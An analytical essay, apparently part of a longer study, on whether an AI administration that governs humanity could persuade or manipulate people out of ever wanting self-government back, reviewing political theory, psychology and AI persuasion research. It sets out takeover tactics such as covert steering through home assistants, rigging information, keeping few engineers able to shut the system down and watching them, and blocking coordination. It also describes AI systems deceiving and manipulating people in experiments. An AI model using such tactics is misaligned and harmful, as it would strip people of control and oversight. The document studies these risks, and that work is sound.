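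*Power and Powerlessness* (Gaventa, 1980) examines why glaring inequality had produced so little protest in the Clear Fork Valley, a poor coal-mining district in Appalachia where a British company owned much of the land. Gaventa concluded that company control had first kept people's complaints out of politics, and that some residents had eventually come to accept the arrangement and even defend it.

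The political scientist James Scott objected that researchers mistake good acting for consent. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), he argued that slaves, serfs and peasants flatter their masters in public but mock them in private, in places such as slave quarters and taverns. The book opens with an Ethiopian proverb about a wise peasant who bows deeply to a great lord and silently farts. Scott also doubted that such people thought their position was inevitable, because they rebelled fairly often. They nearly always lost, so they seem to have been more hopeful than the facts justified.

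Gaventa found this criticism useful. In *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley* (2018), he describes two large community organisations that had grown over the previous forty years out of research into who owned land in the area. Residents who had looked resigned may already have objected privately, or they may have begun to object once they had the facts and some allies. It is hard to tell afterwards which explanation is right.

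Lukes replies that Scott's examples come mostly from societies that used open force, where people have good reason to feign consent. The examples therefore don't show that nobody consents under milder rule. Scott himself suggests that heavy coercion stops people from complying willingly, because they can see why they are obeying. An administration that kept people comfortable would give them more reason to be sincerely content and less to pretend.

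Scott also allows two exceptions, in that people may accept a low position if they have some prospect of rising out of it, or if they have nowhere to talk freely, as in some prisons and thought-reform camps. Few past rulers could impose the second condition on a whole country, but an administration that monitored private conversations through an AI assistant in every home might come close.

### The fox and the grapes

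In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster uses the story in *Sour grapes* (1982) to explain adaptive preferences, desires that shrink to fit what a person can get. He argues that wanting many things one can't have is hard to bear, and that the mind relieves the tension by lowering the value of whatever is out of reach. The fox doesn't choose to do this or know that he has done it.

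Someone might instead decide to want less, as the Stoics and Buddhists recommend. Elster calls this character planning, and thinks it usually works by making people value what they have more, whereas adaptation usually makes them value what they lack less. Adaptation also tends to go too far, making people meeker than their situation requires. Desires can also change through learning. A farm worker who moves to the city and discovers that he likes it will still know that if he moves back. If he had merely adapted to city life, moving back would reverse his preferences too.

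Reversibility is a problem for the administration, because a voter who dismisses self-government because she thinks it is out of reach may want it again as soon as it looks possible. In Elster's example, from research on the American army in the Second World War, soldiers were more frustrated about promotion in the services that offered better chances of it. One explanation is that good chances created excessive hopes. Elster suggests another, that people began to want promotion only when it became realistic.

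Elster separates adaptation from desires that other people implant, and doubts that rulers can implant resignation on purpose. He thinks it can arise only as a by-product of something else, much as nobody can make a person spontaneous by ordering them to be. Resignation may suit the rulers, but in his view people resign themselves because it makes their own lives easier. Lukes is unconvinced and sees no reason why rulers couldn't deliberately teach people to accept their position. The Chinese textbook reform supports Lukes, since the government set out to change students' political attitudes and succeeded. The administration might not need to implant anything, though. If it made the recall look impossible, people might stop wanting it on their own.

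Lukes uses an example from the economist Amartya Sen to illustrate how far adaptation might go. In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, a survey asked widows and widowers about their health. The widows were worse off in health and nutrition, yet only 2.5 per cent of them described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 48.5 per cent of the widowers. The widows may have stopped expecting good health, or they may have learned not to complain to strangers. Even if they had stopped expecting good health, they might still have gladly accepted treatment.

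John Stuart Mill thought upbringing had a similar effect on Victorian women. He wrote in 1869 that men wanted "not a forced slave but a willing one" and had used the whole of education to get her. But in 1866 he had presented Parliament with a petition for women's suffrage signed by about 1,500 women who had grown up with the same moral lessons as everyone else.

### When is acceptance engineered?

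Suppose three neighbours all want the AI administration to stay. The first has compared its hospitals with those of the last human government and concluded that the AI's are better. The second once supported the recall, decided it could never succeed, and now thinks self-government is overrated. The third's assistant has for years steered her away from the subject and praised the administration whenever it came up.

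Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, offers a way to tell them apart. He argues that a preference isn't fully a person's own if it results from covert influence, meaning that its real explanation has to stay hidden from them. The first neighbour could learn everything about how she came to her view and still hold it for the same reasons. The second would have to admit that she thinks little of self-government because she can't have it, and the third that her assistant had influenced her. Either of these two might find new reasons to support the administration, but the original explanation could no longer account for her support.

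By this standard, only the third neighbour's acceptance is engineered by someone else. The second adapted on her own, unless the administration exaggerated how hopeless the recall was to make her adapt.

The first neighbour's case is less clear if the administration published good news about hospitals and suppressed the rest, because she would then have reasoned well from a rigged sample. So it also matters whether she would find out if the facts changed, for example if waiting times tripled, and whether she would then reconsider. Someone who could hear from critics and would change her mind in response to bad news has accepted the administration for reasons, even if an AI first gave her those reasons.

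Upbringing is harder to classify, because everyone gets most of their values from other people. Parents who teach their children to love democracy are also shaping what the children want. But they can usually explain their reasons openly, and the children still love democracy after hearing them. The same could be true of an administration that taught children to love AI rule, if its case were good enough.

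### What the wish for power consists of

People can want power back for several reasons, and removing one of them may leave the others in place.

| Part of the wish | What a voter might think | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Power as a means | People would run the hospitals better | Better hospitals, or a belief that they are better |
| Grievance | They forced my mother out of her home | Redress, an excuse, or someone else to blame |
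| Dislike of domination | Nobody should be able to order me about | Rule that doesn't feel like rule |
| Autonomy for its own sake | I want a say, even if I choose badly | Other choices that feel like enough |
| Moral conviction | It is wrong for machines to govern people | A rival principle that she finds stronger |

If a voter wanted power only as a means to good government, providing good government would remove her wish without any persuasion. Surveys suggest that most people want more than good government. Bratton and Mattes (2001) found that many people in Ghana, Zambia and South Africa supported democracy even though they were disappointed with what elected governments had achieved. Their approval of democracy also depended less on economic results than on whether the government protected their political rights. These were fairly new democracies, and many respondents could remember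 living without such rights. People who had lived comfortably under machines all their lives might answer differently.

### Grievances and the urge to excuse

A grievance depends on knowing about a harm and blaming someone for it, so rulers can prevent one by stopping people from doing either. In Blackwell, Oklahoma, a disused smelter had contaminated the town with lead, zinc and cadmium. *Power, quiescence, and pollution* reports that residents heard in the mid-1990s that the clean-up had succeeded, and learned only in 2006 that the site was still polluting the town. False reassurance can evidently postpone a grievance for about a decade, even among people living with the harm. The study describes elites using other means, including coercion, to keep residents quiet after 2006.

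Some psychologists think people partly persuade themselves to accept their rulers. System justification theory, which John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed in 1994, holds that people are motivated to see their society as fair, even when it treats them badly. The strongest version of the theory predicts that the worst-off will sometimes defend the system most, because they have the most discomfort to explain away. Jost and colleagues (2003) found that poorer Americans were more willing than richer ones to limit people's right to criticise the government.

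That prediction has done badly in larger tests. Brandt (2013) checked it against big surveys from the United States and dozens of other countries and found little support. If anything, low-status groups often trusted the system less. Other critics, including Chuma Owuamalam, Mark Rubin and Russell Spears, argue that disadvantaged people who do defend a system may do so because they expect their group to rise within it. This resembles Scott's exception for people with some prospect of moving up. Many citizens would probably make excuses for the administration, but those it had harmed would probably be no more likely to do so than others.

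### Dislike of being ruled

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that people have resisted domination for as long as they have been human. He reviewed accounts of small foraging and tribal societies and found that they often had no strong leaders because their members acted together to stop anyone from becoming one. If a man boasted or gave orders, the others would first ridicule him. If he persisted, they might ignore him, move away, expel him or, in extreme cases, kill him.

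If Boehm is right, the dislike of being ruled is much older than any political doctrine and would be hard to talk people out of. But it has not always prevented hierarchy. Some foragers on the Pacific coast of North America had nobles and slaves, and most people in recorded history have lived under rulers they didn't choose. Boehm thought humans are inclined to submit as well as to resist. The foragers he described were also reacting to a particular man whom they could see taking too much. It is unclear whether people would react the same way to a polite, impersonal administration that took nothing for itself.

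Laboratory research points to a related motive. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people want a freedom more when they feel it is under threat, a response he called reactance. In one of his early experiments, students rated records and expected to choose one to keep. When they learned that the record they had ranked third was no longer available, they rated it more highly than before. Elster describes the same pattern as the opposite of sour grapes, because forbidding something makes it more attractive.

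When people are denied something, they may want it more or want it less. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) found that certainty affects which reaction occurs. They told participants about a planned restriction, such as a lower speed limit. People who thought it would definitely take effect became more favourable to it, while those who thought it might still fail became more hostile.

This finding suggests that as long as our administration's charter includes a recall clause, discouraging people from using it may make them want it more, because it threatens a freedom they still have. Abolishing the clause for good might provoke anger at first and acceptance later. But a speed limit is a small matter, and the experiments measured opinions within minutes, so they can't show that people would accept losing self-government.

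### Autonomy and conviction

Some people would want a say even if it brought them nothing. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) tested this by letting participants make a risky decision themselves or hand it to someone else, then measuring how much each of the resulting gambles was worth to them. On average, people were willing to accept a less valuable gamble to keep control of the decision.

Self-determination theory, developed by Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, goes further by treating autonomy as a psychological need, alongside competence and close relationships. Chen and colleagues (2015) surveyed people in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. Those whose need for autonomy was better satisfied tended to be happier, even if they didn't especially want more autonomy. People may need autonomy without wanting it, just as they can want an AI's company more while liking it less. If so, a population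 that had lost the desire for autonomy might still be worse off without it, and might eventually notice that something was missing. But these findings are correlations, and being happier may make people feel freer.

The theory is also less of an obstacle to the administration than it seems. Deci and Ryan use "autonomy" to mean acting willingly and in line with one's own values, which a person can do while following someone else's rules. A citizen who chose her work, her friends and her home might have all the autonomy the theory requires and never vote. The gambles likewise involved decisions that one person controlled completely, whereas a voter casts one vote among millions. There is much less evidence that people need a share in collective self-government than that they need autonomy in their own lives.

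Moral conviction may be the hardest part to change, because people who see an issue as a matter of right and wrong are less willing to compromise or to follow the crowd. Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka (2012) put people who opposed torture into a discussion in which everyone else seemed to support it. Many softened their position, but those with stronger moral convictions did so less. The administration could still try to use moral conviction, for example by arguing that human rule would cause deaths and that no decent person could want it. A voter who accepted that argument might defend the machines as firmly as she had once opposed them.

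### Losing hope

A voter may have all five reasons to want power back and still do nothing because she thinks the recall will fail. Psychologists long explained this kind of passivity with an experiment from 1967, in which Steven Maier and Martin Seligman gave dogs electric shocks. Some dogs could stop the shocks by pressing a panel, and others received the same shocks but could not stop them. Later, in a box where any dog could escape by jumping a barrier, most of the dogs in the second group lay there. Maier and Seligman concluded that they had learned to be helpless.

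In 2016, after decades of research on the brain, the same two psychologists concluded that they had got this backwards. Passivity is the automatic response to prolonged harm, and animals have to learn that they have control. When an animal detects that its actions make a difference, part of its prefrontal cortex quiets the region of the brainstem that produces passivity. An early experience of control can also protect the animal against the effects of later shocks it can't escape.

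If something similar holds for politics, rulers can keep people passive without teaching them that resistance is useless, as long as people never find out that it works. The organisers of the recall would do best to start with small victories, such as getting a bus route restored. However, most of this research involved rats and dogs in pain, and the dogs that lay still presumably wanted the shocks to stop as much as the others did. Hopelessness alone would therefore keep people from acting without making premise 1 true, though over the years it could turn into indifference like the fox's.

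### Hidden wishes

People who still want change can come to look as if they don't. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) argues that people who dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak. This preference falsification makes the opposition look weaker still. The Czech dissident Václav Havel described a greengrocer who puts a sign in his window calling on the workers of the world to unite. The greengrocer doesn't care about the slogan but wants to avoid trouble, and everyone who passes sees one more apparent supporter.

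Such a system can collapse without warning. Suppose ten citizens all secretly want the recall. One will sign the petition whatever happens, and one will never sign. Of the other eight, two will sign once they see two names on it, one needs three names, the next needs four, and so on up to eight. The petition stays at one name, and the administration looks secure. Then, after a bad week, one of the two people who needed two names decides that one is enough. She signs, which brings in the other, then the person who needed three, and so on until the petition has nine names. Only one person's requirement changed, and it fell by a single name.

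Kuran thinks this happened in Eastern Europe in 1989. *Now out of Never* (Kuran, 1991) argues that people had given governments they despised "an aura of invincibility" by hiding what they thought. In Leipzig, crowds gathered on thirteen consecutive Mondays that autumn and peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November, according to Lohmann, who reviewed a study of the East German revolution. The Berlin Wall opened three days later. When a polling institute asked East Germans a few months afterwards whether they had expected such a revolution, about three quarters said it had taken them completely by surprise.

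Hidden wishes can last a long time. In an interview with Mounk, *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, Kuran describes how Turkey's secular governments restricted religion from the 1920s onwards, causing resentment that lasted for decades and helped bring Recep Tayyip Erdoğan to power at the start of this century. But Kuran believes that hiding wishes in public eventually changes what people privately want. If nobody criticises the government aloud, people hear fewer arguments against it, and children may never hear any. A wish that parents hid could therefore be absent in their grandchildren.

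### Telling hidden from absent

Neither an administration nor an outside researcher could find out whether citizens had really changed just by asking them. One solution is a list experiment, which lets people answer without revealing their own opinion. Researchers give a randomly chosen half of a sample three harmless statements, such as "I would like cheaper buses", and ask only how many they agree with. The other half see the same three plus "I would like a recall vote". If the averages are 1.6 and 2.0, the difference of 0.4 means that about 40 per cent of people want the recall. If only 15 per cent say so when asked directly, about 25 per cent are hiding it.

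This privacy makes the estimate less precise. If the answers have a standard deviation of 0.9 and each group has 1,000 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the 40 per cent estimate runs from about 32 to 48 per cent. Asking all 2,000 people directly would give a margin of error of less than 2 points, but many of them would falsify their answers.

Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017) used list experiments in Russia in early 2015 to test whether Vladimir Putin was as popular as polls suggested. They estimated his support at about 80 per cent, within 10 points of the result from direct questions, so most of it appeared to be real. Placebo tests suggested that people count slightly too low when the list is longer, so part of the gap may have been artificial. In China, Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) found a larger gap. More than 90 per cent of people expressed support for the Communist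 Party when asked directly, but only 50 to 70 per cent did so in list experiments.

List experiments work only if people trust them. A citizen who thinks an AI system can work out her answer from other data about her may give a false count too. The method can also show only whether people are hiding a wish or don't have it, not whether those without it were engineered to lack it or reasoned their way out of it. Russians who sincerely supported Putin in 2015 had mostly watched state-controlled television. To find out how much this mattered, researchers would have to change what people heard and see whether their support survived, as the experiment with uncensored news in Beijing did.

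### What persuasion could reach

Persuasion is most likely to work on the parts of the wish that depend on beliefs about the world. An administration could plausibly convince many people that it governs well, that someone else caused their troubles, or that the recall is bound to fail. AI systems have already persuaded people of similar claims in experiments.

Hope is probably the easiest target, since people can't observe how many others would sign. But success there would also be the least secure, because a belief that nobody else is signing can collapse quickly. On Elster's account, the desires that had weakened to match that belief could then return.

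The evidence is much weaker for the desire for autonomy, moral conviction and the dislike of domination. It comes from studies of foragers, gambles over small sums and brief discussions among strangers. These studies suggest that the motives are widespread, but not how well they would withstand years of skilled persuasion. Nobody has measured how many people would still want to govern themselves if they believed that machines governed better, felt no resentment towards the machines and could vote them out without risk. Drugs or neural devices might suppress such motives directly, but that would not be persuasion.

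## Superhuman persuasion and what might cap it

How well people's desire for self-government would withstand years of persuasion also depends on how persuasive AI systems can become. The experiments used systems from 2026 or earlier, and an administration that ruled humanity would presumably have better ones.

### What would count as superhuman

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) sorts persuasive ability into rough tiers. The lowest is the median human, followed by the median professional at work, such as a salesperson making a sale or a diplomat negotiating. The peak human tier includes people like Bill Clinton, when talking politics face to face, and Zhou Enlai, Communist China's first premier, in diplomacy. A superhuman persuader would be meaningfully better than these people on several important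 dimensions.

A system could meet that standard, and be a much better politician than Clinton, without any "cognitive exploits". Linch's *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026) uses that term for inputs that would hijack human thinking the way malicious code hijacks a program, such as a phrase that controls whoever hears it.

Linch also uses "persuasion" to cover much more than argument, including building relationships, founding movements and changing what people expect others to do. For example, a general who believes that all the other generals support a coup may join it, and if enough generals believe this, the belief becomes true.

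### Altman's forecast

In October 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he expected AI to achieve "superhuman persuasion" well before it surpassed people in general intelligence. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) quotes the post to show how seriously the industry's leaders take the idea.

Whether Altman was right depends on whether we count performance in experiments or in the world at large. AI has beaten elite debaters and professional canvassers in written conversations, a result that Clark (2026) called definitive in *Import AI 462*. Linch accepts this and places mid-2026 systems between the professional and peak human tiers in experiments, but only between the median human and the median professional in the world at large.

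The main reason is that little seems to have changed outside the laboratory. If AI could do most of what a good salesperson does, firms that depend on persuasion should have adopted it as eagerly as software engineers did. Linch sees only the level of adoption that is normal for office work. This evidence is indirect, since a sales job involves more than talking and firms can be slow to change. Linch concedes that most researchers in the field would probably give more weight to the experiments.

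Linch has also come to think it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion will arrive before AI can do all AI research by itself. If it arrives afterwards, the order Altman predicted will be wrong.

### Bigger models and more facts

One reason to expect a low ceiling on persuasion is that making models bigger has helped less and less. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked 25,982 American adults for their opinion on one of ten policies. Before answering, some read a message of 150 to 250 words by one of 24 language models, others read a message by a human, and a control group read nothing.

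A model of average size, with about 38 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), moved readers by 5.8 points. The effect grew by 1.26 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of size. Making a model ten times larger therefore added about 2.9 points, whether it grew from 1 billion parameters to 10 billion or from 100 billion to a trillion, though the second step takes far more computing power. Some models with 7 to 13 billion parameters were about as persuasive as the best commercial models of early 2024.

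Hackenburg and colleagues also tried a curve that flattens sooner, which fitted the data somewhat better. On that curve, a model with 30 trillion parameters would be only 1.25 points more persuasive than one with 300 billion, compared with 5.8 points on the logarithmic curve. The data don't decisively favor either curve, so the forecast for very large models is uncertain.

The researchers also examined why larger models were more persuasive. Of the features they scored, such as emotional language and length, only one predicted persuasiveness: whether the message was readable, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. The best models already had perfect scores on this feature, so they couldn't become more persuasive by improving on it.

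But a more capable model has little chance to use its abilities in a single message, because it can't ask the reader questions or respond to her. In later experiments with conversations, better post-training increased persuasiveness more than larger model size did. The single-message results are therefore much more informative about leaflets than about assistants.

Post-training may also have limits. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, trained a small Llama model in stages and randomly assigned 835 Americans to read its texts, GPT-4's or neutral ones. The texts covered ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny. Training on persuasive arguments raised the model's persuasive effect by 0.30 standard deviations over the previous stage. The researchers then trained it to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments,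 which added only 0.03, too little to distinguish from zero.

In that experiment, GPT-4 was no more persuasive than the neutral text, which conflicts with most other research. Perhaps reading ten texts in a row is a poor way to persuade people. In any case, we can't infer the limits of all methods from one that stopped working on one small model.

Adding facts must also stop helping eventually, because each further gain takes twice as many claims and people can read only so many. A better system might instead find the one fact that matters most to the person it's talking to. Researchers haven't measured how much more persuasive that could make a system that knows someone well.

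### Getting people to listen

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues, much as Mercier did, that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. Researchers get around this by paying their audiences, but most persuaders have to find their own.

The American midterm elections of November 2026 seemed to offer a test of AI-generated political advertising. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that this spending was more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 cycle. That implies a 2024 total of about $60,000, so the comparison mainly shows how little campaigns had spent before. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90 per cent of the advertisements, and their party did badly. James Talarico won a Senate seat in Texas, although he was among the candidates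 whom opponents most often impersonated with deepfakes (realistic fabricated video or audio). In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026), Republican strategists said that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than their polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

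This is weak evidence, because an election swing has many causes and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. Polls also miss only late changes of mind, since a voter whom an advertisement won over in September would have told pollsters so in October. Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) puts all advertising for the cycle above $7 billion by late October, so AI advertising was less than 3 per cent of the total. Even if AI had doubled the effect of every dollar in that share, it would have been like raising total spending by less than 3 per cent, which no one could detect in the election results.

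It is also unclear how much of the persuading AI did. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counts advertisements that campaigns "generated or enhanced" with AI tools, so an ad with a script by a human strategist and an AI-made background picture could qualify.

Campaign chatbots are closer to what the experiments tested. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting Chris Taylor sent undecided voters texts from a "virtual assistant" that offered to answer questions. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that more than 1.1 million people received the texts and just over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9 per cent. If the conversations had won over one in ten of those who replied, Taylor would have gained about 1,000 votes. The assistant used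 only the group's own material, so it was probably less capable than a leading AI model, but most recipients didn't reply and so couldn't have known how capable it was.

Campaigns in the midterms had the same problem. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who was "personally pretty against AI", adopted chatbots anyway, hoping to make more voters feel heard. Tadepalli cites CBS figures for one campaign in which only 1.7 per cent of targeted voters responded and 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is two or three of every thousand voters targeted. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that some people in the political texting business expect AI to transform it, while others think voters will still find the texts annoying.

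Governments that run covert propaganda have fewer scruples than campaigns but seem to have had no more success. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five operations scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, meaning none gained a real audience. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. However, OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and a successful one might be better at hiding.

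The cost of reaching people also limits how much AI can save. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI can persuade a voter for $48 to $75, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The arithmetic behind such figures is simple:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of getting one voter to take part ÷ share of participants persuaded

Suppose it costs $6 to get a voter into a conversation with an AI, and the AI persuades one in ten. Each persuaded voter then costs $60. An AI twice as persuasive would cut that to $30, but even one that persuaded everybody could not cut it below $6. Going lower would require getting voters into conversations for less, and our administration could do that almost for free if it ran the assistants people already used.

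### Why the ceiling may be high

Some voters now turn to AI on their own. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports a poll in which 15 per cent of respondents expected to get information about the midterms from chatbots, many times the share who answered a campaign's texts. But respondents were sceptical. Only 14 per cent thought AI's information was more accurate than the candidates' own, and 36 per cent trusted neither.

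An AI system can also practise far more than any human. Suppose the administration wants to know whether a new opening line would lower support for the recall by 1 point, and ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, it would need 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 30², or about 14,000, conversations with each version of the opening. A canvasser who has had 10,000 conversations in a career could never run that test, while a system that talked to a million people could run 35 such tests in a day.

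The improvements might not accumulate, because a line that works on a million people the first time may bore or annoy them the next. A deeper problem is that ratings arrive within minutes, but it takes years to find out whether a desire has lasted. The administration could therefore learn quickly how to get better ratings, but only slowly how to change what people would want ten years later.

Experiments may also understate what AI can do because researchers can't ethically let it deceive people freely. Researchers in Zurich nevertheless secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their opinions. The accounts posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others. Linch reports that they used GPT-4o and did better than about 98 per cent of real users. In a similar OpenAI test, in which paid contractors rated its arguments, GPT-4o had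 beaten only about 78 per cent.

We can't attribute the whole difference to lying, because contractors' ratings of an argument and users' changes of mind are different measures. Making up facts also didn't help in the experiments described earlier. But a false identity may work better than a false statistic, since a reader who doubts a number may still feel unable to question someone's account of a rape.

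Persuaders in experiments can also influence people only through conversation. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a world in which AI can talk to a person directly and also influence her allies and nearly everything she reads. People have often stayed wrong when those they trusted were wrong too. If our voter's sister, doctor and newspaper all relied on the same assistant, she might hear its case against the recall from each of them and never think of it as the assistant's view.

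Other systems have learned to steer people without argument. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan trained a neural network to imitate people playing simple games, trained a second system to influence this simulated player, and then tested the second system on real people. In one game, players repeatedly chose between two options and sometimes won a reward. The system decided when each option would give a reward. It had to assign the same number of rewards to both, but it still got people to choose the target option about 70 per cent of the time. It could waste the other option's rewards by assigning them when the player was unlikely to choose that option.

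In *Learning to Lie* (2025), an AI assistant helped 25 teams for ten rounds and then tried to mislead them for fifteen. The teams then scored worse than expected from their early rounds. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 233 people consulted an AI about purchases and personal conflicts. An AI with a hidden aim swayed their choices, and simply telling it to manipulate them could work as well as giving it a set of established psychological techniques.

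These results show that a machine can find weaknesses in how people choose without anyone pointing them out. But the players in Dezfouli's game had no reason to prefer either option, and nobody in any of the three projects had to give up something they cared about. A system that can influence people's choices between options they value equally may have very little effect on their strong preferences.

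*slightly super persuasion will do* argues, though, that a modest edge over humans would be enough. A commenter on it suggests that persuasion mostly consists of working out what someone wants and showing them that they will get it by agreeing. A system that could simulate the person accurately could test many approaches on the simulation and use the best one. This might well win the administration a vote, but it would do so by using desires voters already had, and it offers no method for replacing them.

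### How far the evidence goes

People use "superhuman persuasion" for several claims, and the evidence for them differs greatly.

| Claim | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| AI persuades better than the best humans tested in a text chat | Shown |
| AI can move most people on most matters | Not shown |
| AI can install any desire | No evidence |

An AI could comfortably beat the best human persuaders and still leave most of its listeners' opinions intact, because even the coached debaters moved people by only about 10 points out of 100. To show that AI can move most people on most matters, researchers would have to pick topics at random, include people who would rather not talk, and check that the effects last, since so far they have faded.

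There is no plausible method by which AI could install arbitrary desires. Nearly every success so far used something people already wanted. Donors cared about children, players in Dezfouli's game wanted rewards, and people who grew attached to a friendly AI presumably already liked company. An administration might therefore be able to make people want comfort or companionship more, but these successes give us no reason to think it could make them want whatever it chose.

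### Advisers on the other side

Citizens might also have AI working for them. *Risks from AI persuasion* proposes truthful AI systems that filter what reaches a person, along with bans on manipulative uses of AI. Such a system could check claims as fast as a persuader could write them, which no human can do. If the administration told our voter that recalls had ruined five countries, her system could look up all five before she finished reading.

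There is some evidence that AI advice helps voters. Semra Sevi and her colleagues invited nearly 2,900 politically unaffiliated people under 35 to talk to a chatbot about where the parties stood on the issues that mattered to them. Macdonald (2026) reports that they found big effects on knowledge. But no rival system was trying to mislead those voters.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* doubts this defence, even if the rival systems don't collude. A voter who listens to two AIs disagree still has to judge between them, and it isn't clear how well people can do that when both AIs know far more than they do. An honest adviser may also be unable to catch a lie. If only the administration has the hospital records, the adviser can say that a figure looks odd but can't show that it's false.

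More advisers help only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of five advisers misses half of all misleading claims. A misleading claim gets past all five about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵) if their mistakes are independent, but 50 per cent of the time if they are copies of one model with the same blind spots. If the administration owns all five and has trained them to let its own claims through, they offer no protection against those claims.

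Even independently owned models can repeat the same message. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study which found that chatbots were more likely to reproduce an American party's position coherently when campaign material, official records and press coverage all framed it the same way. An administration that wrote the records and ran the press could therefore influence its citizens' advisers without altering the models. To protect our voter, an adviser would need both an owner outside the administration and sources that the administration didn't write.

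## Could changed desires keep people from ever seeking power back?

An independent adviser could tell our voter what the administration had left out, but that would make no difference if she had stopped caring who governed. For changed desires to keep people out of power permanently, an AI system would have to be able to change what people want (premise 1) and do it to nearly everyone who could act (premise 2). The change would also have to last and extend to people born later (premise 3), and it would have to withstand every other influence (premise 4).

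### Wanting power a little less

The most plausible way to weaken people's wish for power involves little argument. An administration could remove several of their reasons for wanting a new government by running good hospitals, compensating people it had harmed and giving as few orders as possible. Its AI assistants could then try to talk people out of the remaining reasons.

Caplan argues in *The totalitarian threat* (2008) that the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century, which killed over 100 million civilians, needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power. In his view, the brutality served mainly to turn people with ordinary selfish concerns into willing servants. The AI administration would have much better tools and an easier task, since it would need only acquiescence.

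However, nobody has shown that an AI can remove a desire someone holds strongly, and the successes so far relied on desires people already had. A wish with several sources is also hard to remove. Suppose our voter wants power back for five reasons, ranging from better hospitals to moral conviction. If the administration had an 80 per cent chance of removing each reason, independently of the others, its chance of removing all five would be about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

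But it may not have to remove all of the voter's reasons. She signs only if her remaining wish outweighs the bother of signing, so removing three or four reasons might be enough. Premise 1 is much easier to believe in this weaker form, in which the wish survives but is too faint to act on. But the rulers would also be less secure, because a scandal or a long power cut could strengthen the wish again.

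### Eight million holdouts

If the administration succeeded with 99.9 per cent of eight billion people, eight million would still want power back. No known method of persuasion comes close to that rate. Suppose everyone wanted power back at first, and each round of conversations won over 48 per cent of those who still did, the same share of opponents that the AI won over in the debating experiments. Ten rounds would leave about 12 million people who wanted power back, and an eleventh would leave about 6 million. But the people left after each round would surely be harder to persuade than those already won over. If just 1 per cent of people can't be persuaded, at least 80 million will still want power back after any number of rounds.

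Whether eight million is too many depends on what they must do to take power back. If the charter requires signatures from 5 per cent of humanity, they need 400 million signatures and cannot succeed by themselves. But if any one of fifty engineers can shut the system down, one holdout among those engineers is enough.

Suppose the administration has a 99.9 per cent chance of persuading each engineer, independently of the others. It would persuade all fifty about 95 per cent of the time. If a thousand engineers could each shut the system down, it would persuade them all only 37 per cent of the time. The rulers would therefore want as few people as possible to be able to shut the system down alone, and would watch those few closely.

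### One person missing from the crowd

People who want the same thing may still fail to act together, as when everyone waits for someone else to sign a petition first. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed how little can cause this. He imagined 100 possible rioters in a square. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others they must see rioting before they join in, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

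If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends there. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would still describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker. A ruler who understood the first crowd could prevent the riot by winning over one person or offering her a job in another city.

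The ruler might not even have to change that person's desires. She decides whether to join based on how many others she thinks have joined, so she would stay out if she believed an announcement that the wind had broken the window. Everyone in the crowd would still want what they wanted before, so the ruler would have prevented a revolt without premise 1 being true.

This kind of control is fragile unless the ruler also keeps people from talking to each other. Two people with a threshold of 2 are now each waiting for someone else to join. If they can talk, they can agree to join at the same time. Each will then see two other rioters, and the riot will spread as before.

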